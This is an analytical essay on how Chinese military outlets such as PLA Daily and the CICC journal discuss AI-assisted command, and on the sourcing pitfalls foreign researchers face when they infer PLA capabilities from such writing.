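"Algorithmic warfare" became a well-known phrase in April 2017, when US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The team's first job was to use machine learning to help analysts sort through drone video.

The phrase "algorithmic warfare" predates the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Jason Healey used it in the title of a 2013 article about Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Liu and colleagues' paper on command modes cites Healey's article and the 2016 Chinese edition of a book on war in the age of robots, whose first author it lists as "Walker, R.O." This is almost certainly Robert O. Work, whose surname was changed when it was transliterated into Chinese and back into English.

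Chinese writers gave the phrase a much broader meaning. In *A Smarter Battlefield?*, Eastwood (2019) describes a January 2019 PLA Daily article by the analyst Li Minghai about an "algorithm game" (算法博弈). Li argued that the side with superior algorithms could predict the battlefield quickly and accurately, devise the best way of fighting and win before the fighting began. Much of this depended on quantum computing. Li also imagined a "cloud brain" for the force, but Eastwood found no concrete steps towards building it.

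The American phrase may well have inspired the Chinese one, given how closely Chinese military engineers follow American programmes. But Eastwood does not trace such a link, and "algorithm game" is not an exact translation.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *杀伤链视角下算法战制胜机理分析* ("Analysis of the winning mechanism of algorithmic warfare from the perspective of the kill chain"), use the term 算法战 itself. Most of them work at the China Ship Research Institute, and their article appeared in a naval electronics journal, not CICC's. In the abstract, they analyse why algorithms should bring victory, but also acknowledge that decision-making algorithms are difficult to train and use. They propose a framework for training these algorithms across six links of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack.

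That difficulty is a serious problem for the theory, and so is the meaning of "better". If the better algorithm is the one that wins, the claim is true by definition and useless to a planner. The claim could be tested by first measuring the algorithms, for example by their error rates in an exercise, and then seeing whether the side with the lower error rate won. The outcome would also depend on supplies, training and numbers. Approving plans faster would help only if the plans were good, and the commander in the hard case has stopped checking whether they are.

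CICC's journal took up intelligentized operations in 2018, when Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming, who had written about Deep Green two years earlier, published a six-page article titled 智能化作战研究值得关注的几个问题 ("Several important questions of intelligent warfare research"). A later reference list gives it as 2018, 3(4), but volume 3 belongs to 2017, so the list probably reverses the volume and issue numbers. The title presents the field as having unsettled questions but does not identify them.

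### PLA Daily on human authority

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its articles carry more institutional weight than papers in a learned society's journal. In 2026 it encouraged the use of AI in command and warned about the technology's limits. *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* ("Promote a leap in intelligentized command and control capability"), published on 14 July, says in its summary that the intelligent age calls for a matching form of command and control.

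Three weeks earlier the newspaper had printed a short opinion piece by Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026), *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"), which warns against overconfidence in data. They argue that too much information can create new kinds of fog of war instead of clearing the old one. In their view, commanders should use technology to get more detail but must be able to decide without a complete picture. They also warn against using that detail to interfere with subordinates, and say that speed should serve the operation as a whole.

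They reject speed for its own sake, which counts against approving plans as fast as they arrive. But they also tell commanders to seize fleeting opportunities even when information is incomplete, and a commander who approves a plan in five seconds could claim to be doing that. The difference is whether the commander has weighed the risk, which an observer can't tell from the speed alone.

In November the newspaper published another article on the subject, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A close look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"). According to the summary, AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. This description fits programs that turn doubtful reports into plans that appear certain.

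The summary of *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command competence can meet the challenge of algorithms"), from 3 December, gives the newspaper's usual position that human wisdom remains irreplaceable in decisions about war, because people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. According to the summary, algorithms are good at fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing large amounts of information.

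The engineers who write in CICC's publications do not contradict this. They mostly write about assisting commanders, and some cite PLA Daily, which accounts for three of the seventeen references in Liu and colleagues' paper. But the engineers emphasise relieving commanders of work, while PLA Daily's writers emphasise that commanders should keep judgement and responsibility. A commander can keep responsibility without exercising judgement. The commander who approves forty plans without scrutiny remains responsible for them, and a court martial could punish the commander for a disaster, even though no human judgement went into the plans.

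Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that PLA Daily's position is under strain. Lim ran a keyword search on more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final say when AI is used in operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim reads this as evidence of the institution's commitments, not of officers' private beliefs.

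The increase is less striking next to the newspaper's growing interest in AI. Its AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the number of articles asserting human authority rose from the equivalent of 4.7% of that total to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, nearly matching the 3.4-fold rise in those asserting human authority. The newspaper has repeated its position consistently, but the counts are weak evidence that it has become more insistent. A keyword search also can't distinguish a passing slogan from a long argument.

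Lim's main evidence of strain is the purge of the high command. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim says they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. The commission's only remaining members were Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector. The PLA is therefore running out of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable. Lim attributes both the purges and the turn to AI to Xi's distrust of the officer corps.

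The motive is hard to establish. The PLA's interest in AI grew for years before the January announcement, so it did not initially turn to AI as a remedy for those two removals, although Xi may since have come to see it as one. The loss of generals in Beijing is also weak evidence about the lower-ranking officers who would use most of the software.

Lim's point about experience is stronger. The newspaper discusses autonomy in terms of a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, "on the loop", who can intervene, or "out of the loop". An inexperienced commander can formally be in the loop and still be unable to recognize a bad plan, no matter how long they have to read it. Better interfaces and slower decisions would help a commander who knows what to look for, but would do little to make up for inexperience.

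## What foreign researchers can learn from the journal

Foreign researchers who study the PLA's use of AI can't watch the software at work in a Chinese headquarters, so they mostly do open-source analysis, which uses only public material such as speeches, newspapers, procurement notices and journals. The *Journal of Command and Control* seems an obvious place to start because it is devoted to command and some of its authors serve in PLA units.

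### Who cites the journal

Two recent studies with long reference lists do not cite CICC's journal. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects Chinese writing on military AI for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. None of its 96 notes cites the journal. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 journals for RAND, an American research organization. CICC's journal is not among them, and the reference list contains none of its articles. The 16 do include *Command Information System and Technology*, and the reference list has eight articles from it.

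Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, cites a different journal with a confusingly similar name, *Fire Control & Command Control*. In a passage on the history of Chinese command systems in *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) refers to that journal's 2007 survey of tactical data links. The survey supports the modest claim that the PLA developed data links for its services to share, probably on American and NATO models.

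No foreign study found so far bases a claim on an article in CICC's own journal. It is too early to call such citations rare, because Kania's earlier studies, from 2017, 2019 and 2021, and the reports on Chinese military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could still contain some.

Researchers' search methods may explain some of the neglect. The RAND team built its list of journals by snowballing, or following known material to find more. Such a search can miss a journal because nothing in the starting set leads to it. Writers on nuclear strategy have a simpler reason to overlook the journal, since they look for arguments about deterrence in policy periodicals. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan 2026), for example, cites *Military Digest* and *Strategic Decision Research*.

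Researchers who don't read the journal may still come across its authors elsewhere. RAND's reference list includes a 2024 article on hidden backdoors in AI, whose authors include a Li Qiang and a Ju Zhuoya. The same two names are listed first on the article on parallel command that CICC's journal published that year. Li Qiang is a very common name, but the pairing makes a coincidence unlikely. The list also includes an article from *Tactical Missile Technology* with both PREA and OODA in its title, so RAND's readers see some of the journal's vocabulary without reading the journal.

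### From an article to a fielded system

Suppose an analyst reads Li and Ju's abstract and concludes that the PLA will field command software that adapts to each commander. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The authors are close to the PLA.
2. They write what they think.
3. Their views reach the people who decide.
4. Those decisions become fielded systems.

If each of the four premises were 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is invented, but it shows how a conclusion can be more likely false than true even when each step is fairly safe. A smaller claim, such as "people in PLA units are interested in adaptive command software", needs little beyond the first premise.

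Closeness to the PLA is the easiest of the four to check, because Chinese articles usually print their authors' affiliations. But CICC's authors are a mix of military and civilian, and so was even Li and Ju's team. RAND's sample is mixed too, and its reference list includes a model for predicting how many container lorries will arrive at a port and a review of perception and decision-making in self-driving cars. Both might interest a military logistician, but neither appears from its title to show what the PLA thinks. Researchers therefore do best to sort articles one at a time by affiliation and never to treat a whole journal as the PLA's voice. Even then, they can't tell from a unit number whether an author commands troops or works in a laboratory.

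It is much harder to establish whether authors write what they think. An engineer who knows what a fielded system can do may not be allowed to publish it, and Zhou Xianzhong's remark in 2016 about classified technology suggests that this is common. A researcher who needs publications for promotion also has a reason to use the leadership's favourite words, whatever the research is about. Wang and colleagues at RAND treat the close match between the journals they studied and the PLA's public goals as a sign that their sample is representative. But authors would also produce this match if they were repeating those goals to please editors and funders.

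However, the literature also contains unflattering admissions. Su and Yuan quote a 2022 article by Zhao Wei and two co-authors, who wrote that nobody had tested models for assessing threats and allocating targets on real combat data, and that the models were not reliable enough for practical use. Su and Yuan also found Chinese experts divided over whether AI would weaken nuclear deterrence, and these experts would probably agree more if they were repeating an official line. I don't think this settles the matter, because researchers everywhere also describe gaps when they ask for money to fill them.

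Borrowing from the United States creates a different difficulty, because an author may sincerely report someone else's ideas. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts on the uses of AI in nuclear forces, and note that the passage follows a 2019 article by James Johnson in the English-language *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Without that note, a reader would take the passage for original Chinese military thought. They also found that writers at PLA institutes concentrate on other powers' systems and are less explicit about China's own.

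The best answer to this objection is Kania's account, in which the PLA studied American and Russian ideas closely as it built its early command systems, but wanted approaches suited to Chinese conditions and did not merely copy. That account concerns earlier decades, so it doesn't show how original today's papers on AI are. Researchers can look for the point where an author turns from America to China. In a 2022 article on the US Army, which Su and Yuan also quote, Wang Yuanhang complains that the Chinese army's command systems once grew up like separate "chimneys" (American officers call them "stovepipes") for lack of an overall plan. An American source would not have supplied this complaint about the Chinese army.

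The third premise, that the authors' views reach the people who decide, is weak for any journal of this kind. A signed article in a learned society's journal does not state an institution's approved position, so it is not an authoritative source. PLA researchers' views can also differ from the Party's. According to RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026), some of them favour mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Beijing prefers centralized political control. An analyst who read only the researchers' work might predict a looser system of command than the Party will allow.

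Researchers can partly check the journal against procurement records. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These come from the buyer, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants than academic writing is. If a request covers the same subject as a CICC article, somebody with a budget is probably interested in it too. The match wouldn't show that the article persuaded anyone, because the author and the buyer may be following the same instruction from above.

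A request also doesn't show that anything was delivered. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's current forces. The RAND team found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics, but it found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of speeding up the OODA loop or getting several machines to work together. Those two subjects are the closest to CICC's, so the gap between what is published and what the PLA does is probably wide on the topics where the journal would be most interesting.

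The PLA has turned ideas about command into equipment before, but Kania's history shows that this can take decades and that the first version may not do what its planners hoped. In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in "command automation" for the missile force. The Central Military Commission extended the effort to the whole military in 1978, and the systems entered service during the 1980s. They worked as proofs of concept but shared information poorly between services, so the PLA pushed for common standards in the early 2000s and then developed an integrated command platform.

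### Two surveys of Chinese writing

Foreign researchers have tried to reduce the risk of relying on one author by reading many. Pollpeter and Kerrigan did this in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), written for CNA, another American research organization. The RAND survey came out in March 2026.

| | CNA: Pollpeter and Kerrigan | RAND: Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 18 October 2017 to 1 December 2020 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
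| Material | 52 articles from six Party, government and PLA outlets | 16 journals plus news and commentary, more than 100 items in all |
| Selection | Searches for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" | Snowballing for journals, keyword searches for news |
| Depth | Articles grouped by theme | Full texts, summaries or abstracts, depending on access |

CNA looked at 52 articles published on or after the day Xi Jinping told the Party congress that the PLA would speed up military intelligentization. About 36 of them (69%) came from PLA Daily. Over a quarter had authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest-level institute for military science.

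Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that human-machine teaming came up in 34 of the articles. Most writers wanted people to keep command, especially at the strategic level, but a minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex. The two researchers concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what intelligent warfare is.

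The sample is more useful for studying attitudes than engineering. Pollpeter and Kerrigan say that their sources are not research publications, that the writers often give technical questions little attention, and that the opinions may not reflect official policy or the technology in development. CICC's journal, which covers interfaces, planning loops and data in some technical detail, could help with the engineering questions.

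The RAND survey is more technical. It covers journals ranging from *Acta Armamentarii*, on weapons, to *Control Theory and Applications*, as well as publications by faculty at the National University of Defense Technology's College of Intelligence Science. Its main finding is that PLA research on AI concentrates on the kill chain, with logistics a distant second. The writers also worried about scarce data, commanders who understand AI poorly, and new weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

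A finding about emphasis depends heavily on which journals are sampled. Several of the 16 cover weapons, missiles and electronic warfare, so their papers will naturally be about finding and hitting targets. Adding CICC's journal might have raised the share of papers on staff planning and the division of labour between people and machines. It's hard to say by how much, but one journal probably wouldn't overturn the result.

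Foreign readers also reach conflicting conclusions about PLA writings on AI. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article arguing that AI should make up for the professional failings of PLA officers. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, says that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience. Chinese opinion may have changed between the two studies, the studies may have drawn on different texts, or they may differ slightly on what counts as making up for a weakness. Readers who see only the English summaries can't tell which explanation is right.

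### What the writers leave out

The most striking result of the RAND survey concerns an absence. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications pay little attention to several dangers that Western specialists discuss routinely, including AI that acts outside human control and the risk that AI will escalate a conflict. They offer three possible explanations:

- PLA researchers may lack interest in these risks or fail to appreciate them.
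- The discussion may take place in classified or internal journals.
- The PLA may leave such questions to civilian researchers who work on safety.

The team says it cannot tell whether officers are unaware of the danger of escalation or discuss it in secret. If they are unaware, foreign governments have an urgent reason to talk to them about it, but if they already discuss it, a lecture on the subject would only annoy them.

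Earlier writing suggests that some people in the PLA have considered the risk that AI could lead to war. One of the two PLA analysts whom Su and Yuan quote on nuclear forces is Long Kun. In 2022 Long and Xu Nengwu wrote in *Global Review*, an international affairs journal, that nuclear powers should ban AI from their nuclear command systems. The article, which falls outside RAND's period and list of journals, warned of accidental nuclear war if people lost control of the weapons. Some of the writers CNA studied also thought that AI would make first strikes easier and war more likely, and most of the articles in CNA's study came from PLA newspapers.

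RAND's choice of sources may partly explain the silence. An engineer who submits a path-planning algorithm to a control theory journal has little reason to discuss nuclear escalation, and an American engineer would probably leave it out too. RAND compares the PLA's writing with the worries of Western specialists in general. A fairer comparison would set Chinese engineering journals beside American ones, and do the same for strategy journals.

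A topic may also be missing from the literature because writers take it for granted. RAND's team found no PLA articles devoted to making AI "politically reliable", and suggests that the PLA may assume that any system it uses will be. That is plausible, since the Party's authority over the army is often discussed in China. But a similar lack of discussion about escalation has been read the opposite way, as a potential blind spot. Researchers need other evidence to support either reading.

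Limited access makes these problems worse. Many Chinese journals don't put full texts online, so RAND's team had only an abstract or summary for some articles, and the survey doesn't give the proportion. An abstract has room for only the method and the main result, so someone reading it would miss two paragraphs on the danger of escalation near the end of a long article. Many abstracts in CICC's publications also mention no trial, but the full articles might describe one, so the abstracts alone don't show that no trial was run.

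### Translating whole articles

Even a reader with the full Chinese text can mislead others by quoting a fragment of it. Su and Yuan provide a good example that anyone can check, because they print the Chinese beside their English. They quote Wang Yuanhang on an American decision aid called "Dark Green". The Chinese is 深绿, the usual name for DARPA's Deep Green, and the "Dark Blue" that it imitates is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Someone searching English studies for Chinese interest in Deep Green would miss the passage.

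The English version also omits a clause explaining that the software generates its plans by combining the enemy's intentions with "battlefield rules" (战场规则) set in advance. This reliance on preset rules matters because war, unlike Go, has no fixed rules. The English reader learns only that the commander picks the best plan and need not worry about the details.

A third writer could then quote that last idea alone as evidence that Chinese officers want commanders to approve plans without examining them. That reading would be wrong, because Wang is describing what an American programme set out to do, but a reader who saw only the quotation couldn't tell.

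Full translation is the best protection against this. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College publishes complete English translations of Chinese articles on naval affairs. With the complete text, readers can see whose system the article describes, which claims come with conditions, and whether a test appears in the later pages. Engineers who don't read Chinese can also judge the technical content, which a political analyst may not be able to do.

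Translators can't restore what a censor removed, and they work slowly, so they have to choose which articles to translate. Xiao, Li and Liu's 2024 article on interface design would be a good first choice from CICC's journal. If the full text describes specific faults in current command interfaces, it would be evidence about existing equipment, and readers could use it without knowing whether anyone in Beijing had followed the article's advice.
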